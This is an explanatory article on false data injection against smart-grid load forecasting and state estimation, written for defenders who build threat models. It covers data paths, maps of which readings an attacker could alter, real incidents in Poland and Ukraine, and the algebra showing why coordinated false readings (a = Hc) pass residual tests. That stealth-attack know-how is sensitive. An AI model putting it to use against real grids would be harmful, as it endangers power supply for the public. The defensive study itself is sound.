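# Falsified sensor data in smart-grid load and state prediction

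## How meter readings become load and state predictions

A smart grid is an electricity network whose meters, sensors and switches exchange data with control centres over communication links. Its operators rely on two kinds of prediction, both based on sensor readings. A load forecast is a calculation of how much electricity customers will draw at some future time. A state estimate is a calculation of the voltage and phase angle at each point in the network now, from which engineers can work out the power on every line. Both go wrong if someone deliberately falsifies enough of the right readings before they are used. Engineers call this kind of falsification false data injection.

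An attacker will rarely control every sensor. The usual assumption is partial compromise, in which the attacker can alter only some readings. The effect of altering them depends on the route the readings take and on the calculation that uses them.

### From a household to a load forecast

If a house uses 1.4 kilowatt-hours between six and seven in the evening (an invented figure), its smart meter stores that number with a time stamp. According to the US Energy Information Administration's *How many smart meters are installed in the United States*, these meters record usage at least hourly and deliver the data at least once a day. US utilities had about 119 million of them in 2022, roughly 72% of all their electric meters. The meters, together with the networks and servers that collect their readings, make up the advanced metering infrastructure (AMI).

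The meter sends its reading by radio to a data concentrator, which gathers readings from many meters and forwards them. *Review of Cyber-Physical Attacks and Counter Defense Mechanisms for Advanced Metering Infrastructure* (Wei, Puche Rondon and colleagues, 2018) puts the number of concentrators in one network at anywhere from a couple of hundred to thousands, each able to serve thousands of meters. The reading then crosses the utility's own network to a collection server, the AMI head-end, and enters a meter data management system. *Scheduled Daily Bulk Read from AMI HeadEnd*, a description of one such transfer, lists validation (checking values) and estimation (filling gaps) among this system's functions. Some of the readings in a forecaster's history are therefore estimates even when there has been no attack.

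A forecasting model then uses the readings to predict load. In *Evaluating Resilience of Grid Load Predictions under Stealthy Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Zhou, Li and colleagues used a distribution network simulated at Vanderbilt University. They gave a model the last 24 hourly readings from 109 homes and businesses, plus temperature, and had it predict the total load for the next hour. This requires every reading to arrive within the hour. A meter that reports once a day can supply only the previous day's or week's load, or training data.

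Grid operators can forecast load for a whole region without household readings. PJM, which runs the grid for about 65 million people in the eastern United States, tested several forecasting models in 2024. *Hourly Electricity Load Forecasting Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (Wu, Walter and Giacomoni, 2024) lists their inputs as the calendar, the weather, and the area's load at the current hour, the same hour yesterday and the same hour on the previous matching weekday. In Britain, the system operator NESO measures and forecasts regional demand at the points where the transmission network meets the local ones, according to its consultation draft *Energy Forecasting Strategy* (2025). Falsified household readings therefore affect a local utility's forecast much more directly than a national one.

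### From a substation to a state estimate

A voltage reading at a substation usually travels through SCADA, the system through which a control centre reads and commands remote equipment. SCADA collects data such as voltage magnitude and whether circuit breakers are open or closed, according to EPRI (2017), a research institute for the power industry. It also carries commands to the equipment, such as an order to trip a breaker. SCADA reports typically arrive every four to six seconds. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) produces 30 to 60 time-stamped records a second, with phase angles included, according to *Synchrophasor Applications for Wide Area*, a report from the international smart-grid network ISGAN.

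The state estimator reconciles these readings, which never agree perfectly. Suppose three meters at a substation show 60 megawatts (MW) arriving on one line and 40 and 23 MW leaving on two others. The power arriving must equal the power leaving, so the readings are off by 3 MW. If the estimator gives all three meters equal weight, the closest consistent set of values is 61 MW in, and 39 and 22 MW out. The difference between each measurement and its fitted value is its residual, which here is 1 MW in size for every meter.

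A real estimator does this for a whole network at once. Write $z_i$ for measurement $i$, $x$ for the unknown voltages and angles, and $h_i(x)$ for the value that measurement ought to have if the state were $x$. The estimator then looks for the $x$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \frac{(z_i - h_i(x))^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the expected size of the error in measurement $i$, so that accurate sensors count for more. A follow-up test, bad-data detection, flags measurements whose residuals are too large.

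The functions $h_i$ come from the electrical topology, which is the way lines, transformers and switches connect the points of the grid. The control centre works out the current topology from breaker status, so a false breaker status changes the equations themselves instead of putting one wrong number into them, as a false voltage does.

With ordinary SCADA measurements, these equations are nonlinear, so the computer solves them by repeated approximation, typically once every 10 to 30 seconds. PMU voltages and currents relate linearly to the state, so the computer can solve for it directly and much more often. GE Vernova (2025), a supplier of control-room software, presented a PMU-based linear estimator as a backup to the existing one. Since PMUs cover only part of most transmission networks, the SCADA-based estimator remains the main one.

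### What operators do with them

Generators have to produce electricity at the instant someone consumes it, and many power stations need hours of notice, so operators have to forecast load. IEEE's overview *Load forecasting* sorts forecasts by how far ahead they extend: minutes to an hour for balancing in real time, and an hour to a week for deciding which generators to start and for bidding in the day-ahead market. The grid operator PJM makes an hourly forecast that covers the next seven days. It supports a day-ahead market that closes at 11:00, then a second run at 18:00 that checks whether enough generating capacity will be available. A separate five-minute forecast covers the next six hours and goes into economic dispatch, the calculation that finds the cheapest output levels the lines can carry and also sets wholesale prices.

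Operators use the state estimate mainly to find problems on the grid. In network security analysis, they start from the estimated state, simulate the loss of one line or generator, and check whether anything else would overload. In a requirements document, ERCOT (2006), the grid operator for most of Texas, listed this analysis and economic dispatch as applications that use the estimator's data.

NESO uses demand forecasts to calculate future power flows and voltages, so an error in the load forecast causes an error in the predicted state of the network.

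For a defender, the bigger difference is how operators check each prediction. They can compare a forecast for seven o'clock with the metered load soon after seven, and a run of bad forecasts shows up in the error statistics unless the attacker is also falsifying the metered load. They can't check a state estimate this way because nobody independently measures the true state of the whole grid, so they routinely judge an estimate by whether the readings agree with each other.

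### The models behind the forecasts

**Linear regression** fits the straight-line relationship that best matches past data. A simple load model might be $\hat L = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 L_{\text{yesterday}}$, where $\hat L$ is the forecast, $T$ is the temperature and the $\beta$s are fixed numbers learned from past data. Texas RE (2026), the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, lists linear regression among the common algorithms for short-term load forecasting. The effect of falsified data is also easiest to assess in this model, because changing yesterday's load by 10 MW always moves the forecast by $10\beta_2$ MW.

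**Tree ensembles** combine many decision trees, each a short chain of if-then splits on the inputs. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost is the best-known implementation of gradient boosting.

**Recurrent networks** process a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, updates its memory by the rule $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$, where $c_t$ is the memory after step $t$, $g_t$ is the new content, and $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. The values in $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much old memory to keep and how much new content to add. Because the memory persists, a false reading in the morning can still affect that night's forecast.

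**Graph networks** treat meters or substations as nodes and the connections between them as edges. Over several rounds, the model combines each node's values with those of its neighbours, which lets it use the layout of the grid. A false value at one node can spread to the nodes around it in the same way.

**Pretrained time-series models** have already been trained on large collections of data, and can forecast a new series from its recent history with few or no local examples. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied three in *Detect, Repair and Audit*: TimeGPT, trained on time series from many fields; TimesFM, which uses a decoder design common in language models; and TimeLLM, which adapts an existing language model to numerical series. A utility using one of these models may have no control over the training data, but it still supplies the recent readings that the model forecasts from.

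State estimation is still mostly done by solving equations, as described above. Researchers have also built versions that use machine learning, including a neural network constrained by the physics of the grid. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) includes this network in its review.

### What control rooms run

Zheng (2025) reported in *AI in Grid Operations and Planning* that ISO New England has used neural networks for more than twenty years to forecast load up to seven days ahead, with error goals of 1.8% from October to May and 2.6% from June to August. Given those goals, a falsification that moved the forecast by one percent would be hard to distinguish from ordinary forecast error.

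ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two deployed tools, one that predicts the charge held in batteries across the system and one that predicts the demand of large flexible customers. Each averages several models, most of them tree-based, and an LSTM provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather. At PJM, Wu and colleagues compared XGBoost, which is also tree-based, with a plain neural network, an LSTM and a transformer (the architecture behind language models). XGBoost was much faster and slightly more accurate. Against the forecast then in production, it cut the typical error from 1,909 to 1,523 MW in one comparison and from 1,835 to 1,267 MW in another. The Vanderbilt group attacked an LSTM by following its gradients. Tree ensembles don't have usable gradients, so an attacker would need another method, though such methods exist.

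Grid-India has tested a neural network on data from January 2025 to forecast day-ahead demand for the whole country (Patel, Subhlaxmi and colleagues, 2026, *ANN Based Day Ahead Forecasting Model for All India Demand*). NESO has run a new forecasting platform since November 2024 and plans to add more machine learning and more weather suppliers. It says its past reliance on a single weather supplier created a single critical source of error. Power Technology reported that Hydro-Québec runs deep networks alongside its older models and refers large disagreements between them to a person. This is a sensible guard against a faulty model but a weaker one against faulty data, since two models given the same false readings may well agree.

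People do not always approve a decision before it takes effect. Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, says it has a tool that decides how much balancing energy the system needs and activates it automatically, while staff keep an overview. Records are also often poor. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert says that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or why it acted. Even errors that nobody is trying to hide can last a long time. ERCOT traced most of its market-price anomalies to erroneous inputs to the dispatch calculation, and some such problems could go unnoticed for more than six months under its rule-based checks.

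### Where falsification enters

Besides its electrical topology, a grid has a communication topology, the tree of devices that carries readings from meters to the control centre. In Wei and colleagues' model, each device below the root combines the data from the devices beneath it and passes the result up. Whoever controls a device can potentially alter all the data that passes through it.

The communication network need not follow the layout of the power lines. Two houses on the same street transformer may report through different concentrators, and one concentrator may serve houses on several power lines. A utility can check the houses' readings by comparing their sum with the reading from the transformer's own meter. But if all these readings pass through the same compromised concentrator, the attacker can make the totals match.

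The effect of falsified data also depends on whether it reaches the model during or after training. In an evasion attack, the attacker falsifies the inputs to a trained model, changing $x$ to $x + r$, which shifts the forecast but leaves the model unchanged. In a poisoning attack, the attacker falsifies the training data, which makes the model itself wrong. Zhang and colleagues treat these as separate attacks with different mathematics. In a working utility, one false reading can do both, because it distorts today's forecast and is then archived and used in the next retraining. PJM (2023) listed routine retraining of its neural networks among the ways it keeps forecast error down, and the models in its 2024 tests were trained on seven years of historical data. A conventional state estimator has no training step, so it is vulnerable through its current measurements and its model of the grid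 network.

Research on the problem began with state estimation. In 2009 Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed that an attacker who knows the grid's equations can coordinate false measurements so that they pass the residual test. Researchers later turned to learned forecasters. In 2019 Yize Chen, Yushi Tan and Baosen Zhang attacked load forecasts by falsifying weather data, and the Vanderbilt group attacked them by falsifying meter readings.

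## Mapping which readings an attacker could alter

Before testing a forecast or state estimate against false data, a defender needs a map of the readings an attacker could falsify from each device.

The map is easiest to build by tracing each input back from the predictor. For example, the six o'clock reading from a particular house leads back through the database that stores it, the head-end server, the concentrator and the meter. That reading goes on the list for each of these. Tracing every input also reveals devices that network diagrams tend to omit, such as the archive that supplies the data for retraining.

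### Why reach grows toward the top of the tree

Let $R(d)$ be the set of readings that pass through device $d$ on their way to the predictor. For a meter, $R(d)$ normally contains one customer's readings. For a concentrator, it contains the readings from every meter below it, and for the head-end, it contains all readings. An attacker who controls several devices reaches the union of their sets, so a concentrator adds no readings if the attacker already controls the head-end. Abdallah, Zheng and Shroff noted in *The Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Smart Grid Performance* (2015) that a few nodes or links can give access to a large amount of metering data.

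If the 109 meters in the Vanderbilt simulation reported through six concentrators, five with 18 meters each and one with 19, an attacker could alter about a third of the readings by breaking into either 36 separate meters or two concentrators. The concentrators are invented for illustration.

Zhou and colleagues let their simulated attacker alter the readings of 32 of the 109 meters by up to 20% each. They capped the number partly because compromising each sensor takes resources. In the invented network, the attacker needs those resources for each device, and compromising two concentrators is enough to reach 36 or 37 meters. The simulated attacker favoured the meters whose readings moved the forecast most, regardless of their place in the communication topology, so its 32 meters would almost certainly include some behind every concentrator. An attacker with two concentrators can alter only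 the readings that pass through them. There are only 15 possible pairs, so a defender can test them all.

Real networks can differ from a simple tree. In a radio mesh, meters relay one another's messages, so an attacker who controls one meter may be able to alter several neighbours' readings. Other networks have no concentrators. *Towards Incident Response Orchestration and Automation for the Advanced Metering Infrastructure* (Lekidis, Mavroeidis and Fysarakis, 2024) describes a system in which meters send their readings over the cellular network straight to the head-end. The head-end still handles every reading, and it also sends configuration changes and software updates to the meters. Someone who controls it may therefore gain control of the meters too, unless the meters independently check where an update came from.

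Readings used for a state estimate are most naturally grouped by substation. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) models each monitored point of the grid as having a PMU and a remote terminal unit, which collects local measurements and reports them through SCADA. An attacker who controls both can falsify the readings for the voltage at that point, the power entering or leaving the grid there, and the flow at the near end of each connected line. The flow at the far end is measured at another site, and that reading, if unaltered, can expose the false one.

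The map needs separate entries for the communication network between the substations and the control centre. In *Network-layer Protection Schemes against Stealth Attacks on State Estimators in Power Systems*, Vuković, Sou and colleagues used a model of that network to study the estimator's vulnerability.

### What authentication changes

Whether an attacker who controls a concentrator can alter readings depends on where the cryptographic protection starts and ends. With link-by-link protection, the meter and the concentrator share one key, and the concentrator and the head-end share another. The concentrator checks and decrypts each message, then protects it again for the next link. This stops an outsider who intercepts the radio signal, but someone who controls the concentrator can replace the decrypted reading before it is protected again, and the head-end will accept the result as genuine.

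With end-to-end message authentication, the meter attaches a tag

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(\text{meter number}, \text{time}, \text{reading})$$

where MAC is a standard function for computing such tags and $k$ is a secret key that only the meter and the head-end hold. The head-end recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. An attacker at the concentrator doesn't have $k$ and so can't make a valid tag for a changed reading. The attacker can still drop the message or hold it back.

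For the invented network, the difference looks like this:

| What the attacker controls | Protection link by link | End-to-end authentication |
|---|---|---|
| One meter | Rewrite 1 meter's readings | Rewrite 1 meter's readings |
| One concentrator | Rewrite 18 or 19 | Drop or delay 18 or 19 |
| Two concentrators | Rewrite 36 or 37 | Drop or delay 36 or 37 |
| Head-end | Rewrite all 109 | Rewrite all 109 |

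So with end-to-end authentication, an attacker must compromise 36 devices instead of two to alter a third of the readings. A compromised meter will still put a valid tag on a false reading, and someone who can edit the stored history can change any reading after the head-end has checked it. End-to-end authentication also requires the head-end to receive the individual readings. If a concentrator forwards only their total, as in Wei and colleagues' model, the head-end can't check the meters' ordinary tags against that total and has to rely on the concentrator's sum.

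Some links have no such protection. *False Data Injection Threats in Active Distribution Systems* (Husnoo, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) lists Modbus, which is common in field equipment, among the protocols that still lack proper security mechanisms. Anyone who can insert messages on such a link can falsify the readings it carries, so the map needs to include these links as well as devices.

Attackers can also do damage by dropping or delaying messages. In *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure*, Stoll, Pottkamp and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker on the wide-area network who can drop or delay encrypted messages but can't read or change them. For some configurations in use, they put the longest theoretical delay at roughly 48 hours, because an encrypted session may stay open that long and the encryption protocol itself doesn't make messages expire.

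The 48-hour figure comes from work on control signals to equipment such as solar inverters and heat pumps, so it doesn't carry over directly to meter readings. A late reading with an authenticated time stamp shouldn't pass for a current one, but it would still be missing when the forecast ran, and the utility would have to substitute another value. In one of their tests, Zhou and colleagues substituted zeros for the readings their detector had flagged. If a utility did the same for missing readings, an attacker at one concentrator could remove 18 customers' load from the forecast's inputs without forging any messages.

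The German system also shows why a defender should check where encryption ends. On the channel that Stoll and colleagues studied, the gateway on the customer's premises ends one encrypted session and opens another. Unless the application adds its own protection, someone who controlled the gateway could rewrite messages, as they could at a concentrator with link-by-link protection. Stoll and colleagues exclude this attack from their threat model by assuming that the attacker has no access to the gateway.

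### Questions for a threat model

The map gives the most that anyone could alter from each device. A threat model describes a particular attacker, and it should answer at least these questions:

- **Which channels can the attacker write to, and for how long?** The Vanderbilt predictor takes in 2,616 meter readings for each forecast, so one false reading will usually change little. Lekidis and colleagues argue that an attacker has to falsify many consecutive measurements to achieve anything.
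- **Which channels can the attacker read?** It is hard to write plausible false values without knowing the normal ones. The attacker in Islam and colleagues' study sees only the present and past readings of the sensors under attack. Encryption hides the content of messages but not always their size and timing, and Stoll and colleagues assume that an attacker can use these to pick out the messages worth delaying.
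- **What does the attacker know about the grid, the predictor and any detector?** Zhou and colleagues assume full knowledge of both the predictor and the detector. Islam and colleagues assume no knowledge of the network model, the estimator or the detectors, and have the attacker learn approximate relationships between voltage and power from past readings.
- **Which inputs come from outside the utility?** Weather is the obvious one, and the one that Chen, Tan and Zhang's attack used. A weather feed doesn't pass through any meter or concentrator, so a map drawn from the communication topology alone will miss it.

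Some utilities get even their load data from outside, through aggregators, which are companies that collect usage data from many customers and report it for billing and demand forecasting. Koushyar, Guirguis and Atia (2025), in *Topology-Aware Hybrid FDIA Against Third-Party Aggregators in Smart Grids*, simulated 5,000 customers, five aggregators and two substations, with one aggregator under the attacker's control. If the customers are split evenly, the attacker controls 1,000 customers' reports. They also found that attacks were considerably more damaging when the split was uneven and one aggregator dominated.

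In a load redistribution attack, the attacker raises some customers' reported loads and lowers others', keeping the aggregator's total close to what the utility expects. To do this well, the attacker has to know which substation each customer is connected to, because moving load between two customers on the same substation leaves that substation's total unchanged. The map should therefore record each reading's place in both the electrical and communication topologies. For example, if two concentrators each have 18 meters but one serves houses on more power lines, that one may give an attacker more ways to move load.

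### How much access studies assume

Many published attacks assume that the attacker has far more access than a map of alterable readings would show. Islam and colleagues sorted 20 earlier studies by their assumptions about sensors and attacker access. In six, every point of the grid has sensors and the attacker alters every measurement. In twelve, every point has sensors but the attacker can alter only some measurements. In the other two, the operator has sensors at only some points and the attacker controls only some of those sensors, which Islam and colleagues consider the most realistic case.

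The assumed level of access matters because an attacker who can write every measurement can invent a complete and consistent state of the grid. An attacker with partial access has to make the false values agree with the unaltered readings that the estimator still receives. Missing sensors also hinder the attacker. Some control centres fill the gaps with pseudo-measurements, which are estimates they produce internally, so an attacker on the communication links can't alter them directly. However, operators often base these estimates on past loads, so falsified meter readings could still affect them.

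Fewer sensors means fewer unaltered readings that could contradict a false one, so having few sensors does not by itself make a grid more secure. An attacker who controls the only sensor in an area may have an easier job than one who controls half the sensors in a well-monitored area.

Assuming that an attacker can alter every reading is still useful as a worst-case test. If a defence passes, the map of alterable readings hardly matters. Most defences would fail, however, and that result doesn't show which concentrator or substation to secure first. To decide that, a defender has to test the sets of readings that an attacker could alter through particular devices.

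Islam and colleagues also say that an outside attacker rarely gains write access to every sensor. That sounds reasonable, but recent events in Poland suggest that attackers can get into many similar sites at once.

### What attackers have done so far

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. CERT Polska, the national incident-response team, published its findings a month later in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. Every site had a combined firewall and remote-access device that was reachable from the internet, with accounts that required no second login factor. The attackers had administrator rights on these devices and used them to reach the sites' remote terminal units. They logged into the units with default credentials and disabled them by loading corrupted firmware or deleting files. The farms kept generating, but the local grid operators could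 no longer communicate with them or control them remotely.

Remote terminal units collect the readings that a site sends to the grid operator, so the attackers were well placed for false data injection. They instead sabotaged the units with corrupted firmware that stopped them from starting, which is presumably much easier than making them report plausible false values. CERT Polska lists no falsified measurements among the attackers' actions. Polish operators typically require these sites to communicate with SCADA over a serial link, which makes it harder for an intruder to move from a wind farm into the operator's own network. The link wouldn't stop false readings, though, because its purpose is to carry readings.

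CERT Polska also says that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites. A count of devices can therefore overstate how many separate break-ins an attacker needs. If the six invented concentrators shared one maintenance password, an attacker who learned it could get into all six and, without end-to-end authentication, alter all 109 meters' readings. A defender should count devices that share a password, a key or a remote-access service as one device.

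On the same day, the attackers tried to wipe computers at a large heat-and-power plant, but security software stopped them. CERT Polska found signs of intruders there dating back to March 2025, who were particularly interested in the industrial control systems. It couldn't confirm that the same group was behind the earlier activity. An attacker who spends months inside a network could have time to collect the kind of measurement history that Islam and colleagues' method needs.

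The attackers reached a second, smaller plant by a route that a tree of meters and concentrators would not include. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, they first got into a wind farm's cellular router, which gave them access to a private mobile data network that the grid operator ran for its sites. A misconfiguration let any device on that network connect to any other. The attackers found a controller belonging to the plant, logged in with default credentials and used it to enter the plant's control network. They then stopped several industrial controllers, which briefly shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system.

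CERT Polska found that the same configuration is common in Poland and believes it is widespread elsewhere. It recommends isolating devices on such networks from one another. Without that isolation, $R(d)$ underestimates an attacker's reach, because someone who controls one device may be able to break into others on different branches of the tree. A defender should therefore check which devices can open a connection to which others, as well as which devices forward readings.

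The best-known cyberattack on a power grid took place in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. Husnoo and colleagues report that the attackers gained unauthorised access to SCADA and tampered with circuit breakers, cutting power to more than 225,000 customers for several hours. Papers on false data injection sometimes cite the attack as an example, although tampering with the breakers involved false commands. Access to SCADA might also have let the attackers change readings, but Husnoo and colleagues don't report that they did.

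Meter tampering involves false readings. Lekidis and colleagues mention an attack on smart meters at electric-vehicle charging stations owned by a company in the Public Power Corporation group. The attack led to customers being charged an average of $2,000 each. They cite only a blog post and don't explain how the attackers got in. In their risk assessment, they rate meter tampering and electricity theft as more likely than large-scale malware but less harmful to the grid. They add that false readings distort demand forecasts. Someone who only wants a lower bill can therefore make a forecast less accurate without intending to.

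None of these cases includes a report of measurements falsified to distort a load forecast or state estimate, but that is weak evidence that nobody has tried. In Poland, the attackers erased many of the logs, and staff at the smaller plant unknowingly deleted more when they reset the controllers to restart the plant. The staff had at first blamed the stoppage on a contractor's mistake. If people can mistake a stopped turbine for an accident, they could easily take a slightly wrong forecast for ordinary error. The Polish attacks are good evidence that an attacker can gain control of devices that report readings at dozens of sites. The evidence that an attacker could then use this access to distort predictions without being noticed still comes mainly from simulations.

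## Why false measurements can pass the standard residual test

The standard test of a state estimate checks whether the readings agree with one another. It works well against a faulty meter, because a wrong reading rarely fits the readings around it. But an attacker who alters several readings together can make them fit.

### The estimate and its two tests

The algebra is simplest in the DC power flow model, which despite its name approximates an ordinary alternating-current grid. It assumes that voltages have their normal magnitude, that lines have no resistance, and that the phase angles at the two ends of a line differ only slightly. The power on a line is then the difference between those angles times the line's susceptance, a fixed number for how readily the line carries power. Every reading becomes a weighted sum of angles plus an error:

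$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $z$ holds the $m$ readings, $x$ the $n$ unknown angles and $e$ the measurement errors. The matrix $H$ depends only on the electrical topology and the properties of the lines. Weighted least squares then has a direct solution,

$$\hat{x} = (H^{T}WH)^{-1}H^{T}Wz$$

where $W$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights $1/\sigma_i^2$. The residuals are $r = z - H\hat{x}$.

The chi-square test adds up the squared residuals, each divided by its error variance, to get $J = \sum_i r_i^2/\sigma_i^2$. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, $J$ follows a chi-square distribution with $m-n$ degrees of freedom, which is the number of readings beyond the minimum needed to find the angles. With a 95% threshold, the test flags unfalsified readings 5% of the time.

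The largest-normalised-residual test checks readings one at a time. It divides each residual by its expected standard deviation and flags the reading with the largest result if that result exceeds a limit, often 3. The software can then remove the flagged reading and solve again.

Now suppose an attacker adds a vector $a = Hc$ to the readings, where $c$ is any set of changes to the angles. The new estimate is

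$$\hat{x}_a = (H^{T}WH)^{-1}H^{T}W(z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c$$

and the new residuals are

$$r_a = z + Hc - H(\hat{x} + c) = r$$

The estimate moves by exactly $c$ and the residuals stay the same. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because both tests use the same residuals as before. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) explains this geometrically. The chi-square statistic measures how far the readings are from the nearest set of readings that the grid could physically produce. The attacker shifts the readings so that they are just as close to a different physically possible set.

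### A three-bus example

A bus is a point where lines, generators or loads connect. In an invented example with three buses, a line of susceptance 1 joins each pair. The flow meters show $P_{12} = 0.1$, $P_{13} = 0.2$ and $P_{23} = 0.1$ in units of 100 MW, each with an expected error of 0.01. A generator at bus 1 supplies all the load.

With the angle at bus 1 set to zero, the model is $P_{12} = -\theta_2$, $P_{13} = -\theta_3$ and $P_{23} = \theta_2 - \theta_3$. Three readings for two unknown angles leave one degree of freedom, so the 95% threshold is 3.84 and the test checks only whether $P_{12} + P_{23} = P_{13}$.

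| | Honest readings | $P_{12}$ raised by 0.1 | $P_{12}$ and $P_{13}$ raised by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated $\theta_2$, $\theta_3$ | −0.1, −0.2 | −0.167, −0.233 | −0.2, −0.3 |
| Test value $J$ | 0 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Apparent total load | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

When the attacker raises $P_{12}$ alone, the readings disagree by 0.1. Least squares spreads the disagreement evenly, so each residual is 0.033 in size and $J = 3 \times (0.033/0.01)^2$, or about 33. The operator can tell that something is wrong but not which meter is at fault, because all three normalised residuals are the same size. With otherwise perfect readings, the attacker could raise $P_{12}$ by up to about 0.034 and still pass the test, because $J$ would stay below the threshold.

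Raising both readings corresponds to $c = (-0.1, -0.1)$. The test value is zero, and the control centre sees 20 MW of load that doesn't exist.

The single check in this example is around a loop of lines. *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, when the readings are line flows in the DC model, the residual test checks only whether the angle differences add up to zero around each loop. The standard 118-bus test grid has 186 lines but only 69 independent loops. If a line belongs to no loop, a single flow reading on it can take any value without leaving a residual. Most real estimators also use some readings of the power entering or leaving buses, which add further checks.

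### How many meters it takes

In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) worked out how many meters an attacker would need. They assumed the attacker knows $H$ and can alter either a fixed set of meters or any meters up to a limited number. They ran the attack in the DC model on five standard IEEE test grids with 9 to 300 buses, using readings of the power at every bus and on every line.

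An attacker who could choose which meters to falsify needed only four in each of the five grids, even though the largest has 1,122. Four meters are enough to falsify the angle at a bus connected by a single line, because only the power at that bus, the power at its neighbour, and the flow at each end of the line have to be changed. Shifting a particular angle by a chosen amount took more meters. In the 300-bus grid, it took up to 27 if other angles could also change, and up to about 40 if they had to stay the same.

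Attackers with randomly picked meters did much worse. With 30% of the meters, they could find an undetectable falsification about 60% of the time in the 300-bus grid and 10% of the time in the 118-bus grid. An attacker with more than $m-n$ meters can always find one. In the three-bus example, any two meters are enough.

An attacker who breaks into a substation gains access to readings from electrically close meters, which are the ones they need to alter together. The random trials therefore probably understate what someone could do from a few substations, even though the meters there wouldn't be an ideal set.

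Liu and colleagues also extended the attack to use the error that the test tolerates, such as the 0.034 above. An attacker who controls too few meters to produce an exact $Hc$ can still introduce an error of limited size.

Liu, Ning and Reiter identified several practical limits on these attacks. The attacker must know the grid's current configuration, which is normally available only in control centres and changes with maintenance and equipment failures. Many meters are physically protected. Experienced operators might notice something odd, and the DC model loses accuracy on large grids. In the 2009 version of their work, the researchers had warned of possible catastrophic effects, but by 2011 they concluded that such attacks "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids".

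Physical protection now looks like the weakest of these limits, because the attackers in Poland reached remote terminal units through internet-facing devices.

### Does the attacker need to know the grid?

Unfalsified readings always lie close to values of the form $Hx$, so an attacker can learn which values fit that form from a long enough record of readings. Someone who watched the three flow meters in the example would notice that $P_{12} + P_{23}$ always equals $P_{13}$, and could falsify the readings so that they still satisfy this relation, without knowing anything about the lines. *Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2014) turns this idea into an attack and tests it on grids of 14 and 118 buses.

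Li and colleagues measured how much an attacker could learn from 186 noisy snapshots of every line flow in the 118-bus grid. Their method recovered more than 99% of the relationships that the residual test checks when noise was about 6% or less, and about 91% at 10% noise. But an attacker would need read access to every line flow to use this method.

The problem is harder with the nonlinear equations that real estimators use. Li and colleagues could learn the relationships when they supplied the topology, and they say that learning them from measurements alone remains an open problem. But an attacker needs only enough of the relationships to build one useful set of false values. Islam and colleagues tested an attacker with no grid model against a nonlinear estimator on a 300-bus grid. The false data passed the chi-square test 83% of the time and the largest-residual test 86% of the time,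 averaged over cases with 10% to 100% of the sensors compromised.

Those rates are high for a single snapshot, but the attacker is less likely to pass every test over a day. The simulated readings were hourly, and if the hours were independent, the chance of passing the chi-square test 24 times in a row would be about 1%. The hours are surely not independent, so the real chance could be much higher. Still, an operator who investigates repeated alarms is more likely to catch this attacker than to catch one who knows the grid exactly.

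An attacker who knows part of a grid's topology can be easier to detect than one who knows very little. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) varied how much of a false change the attacker could make consistent across a 14-bus grid. The detection rate was highest in the middle of the range, where the attacker altered many readings but got some of them wrong. It fell to the false-positive rate only when the attacker knew the whole topology.

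Frequent changes to the grid are less of an obstacle than Liu and colleagues suggested. Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010), in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, proved for a linearised model that the same false data keep working after changes in line parameters or operating conditions, as long as these don't affect the lines whose flow readings the attacker falsifies. The attacker needs current knowledge of one area, not of the whole grid. (For the same reason, a defender can deliberately change line parameters to expose false data, a method that belongs with detection.)

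### Does a nonlinear estimator help?

Real estimators mostly use the full AC equations, $z = h(x) + e$, and a change of the form $Hc$ doesn't satisfy them exactly. An attacker who knows those equations and the current state can choose a false state $x_a$ and add

$$a = h(x_a) - h(x)$$

The altered readings then equal what the grid would have produced in state $x_a$, plus the original errors. Hoque and colleagues tried this on a simulated 118-bus grid with a full AC estimator. The chi-square value stayed at 417, against a threshold of 539, and the largest normalised residual at 2.95, just under the limit of 3. The estimate of the targeted angle moved by 4.02 degrees.

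Using the AC equations doesn't stop false measurements from passing the residual test, but it makes the attack harder because an attacker who works from the simpler DC model makes errors. How much those errors matter depends on the test. In Hoque and colleagues' 14-bus simulation, the AC chi-square test kept flagging data designed with the DC model until the attacker knew somewhere between half and all of the topology.

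Teixeira and colleagues got a more worrying result when they tested real control-centre software on a virtual network of 14 substations and 27 buses. The software solved the nonlinear equations and ran the largest-normalised-residual test. The attacker used the DC model, ignored the current operating state, and tried to falsify the flow on one line, nominally 260 MW, by changing seven readings from five substations. No shift up to 150 MW triggered a bad-data alarm, and the estimated flow moved by slightly more than the attacker intended.

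| Intended shift (MW) | Shift in the estimated flow (MW) | Contingency warnings |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 |
| 50 | 51.0 | 2 |
| 100 | 101.5 | 10 |
| 150 | 152.3 | 27 |
| 200 | No solution | – |

When the attacker falsified only the target reading, the software detected and removed it once the shift exceeded 30 MW. A coordinated attack, which also falsified other readings, went undetected with a shift five times that size.

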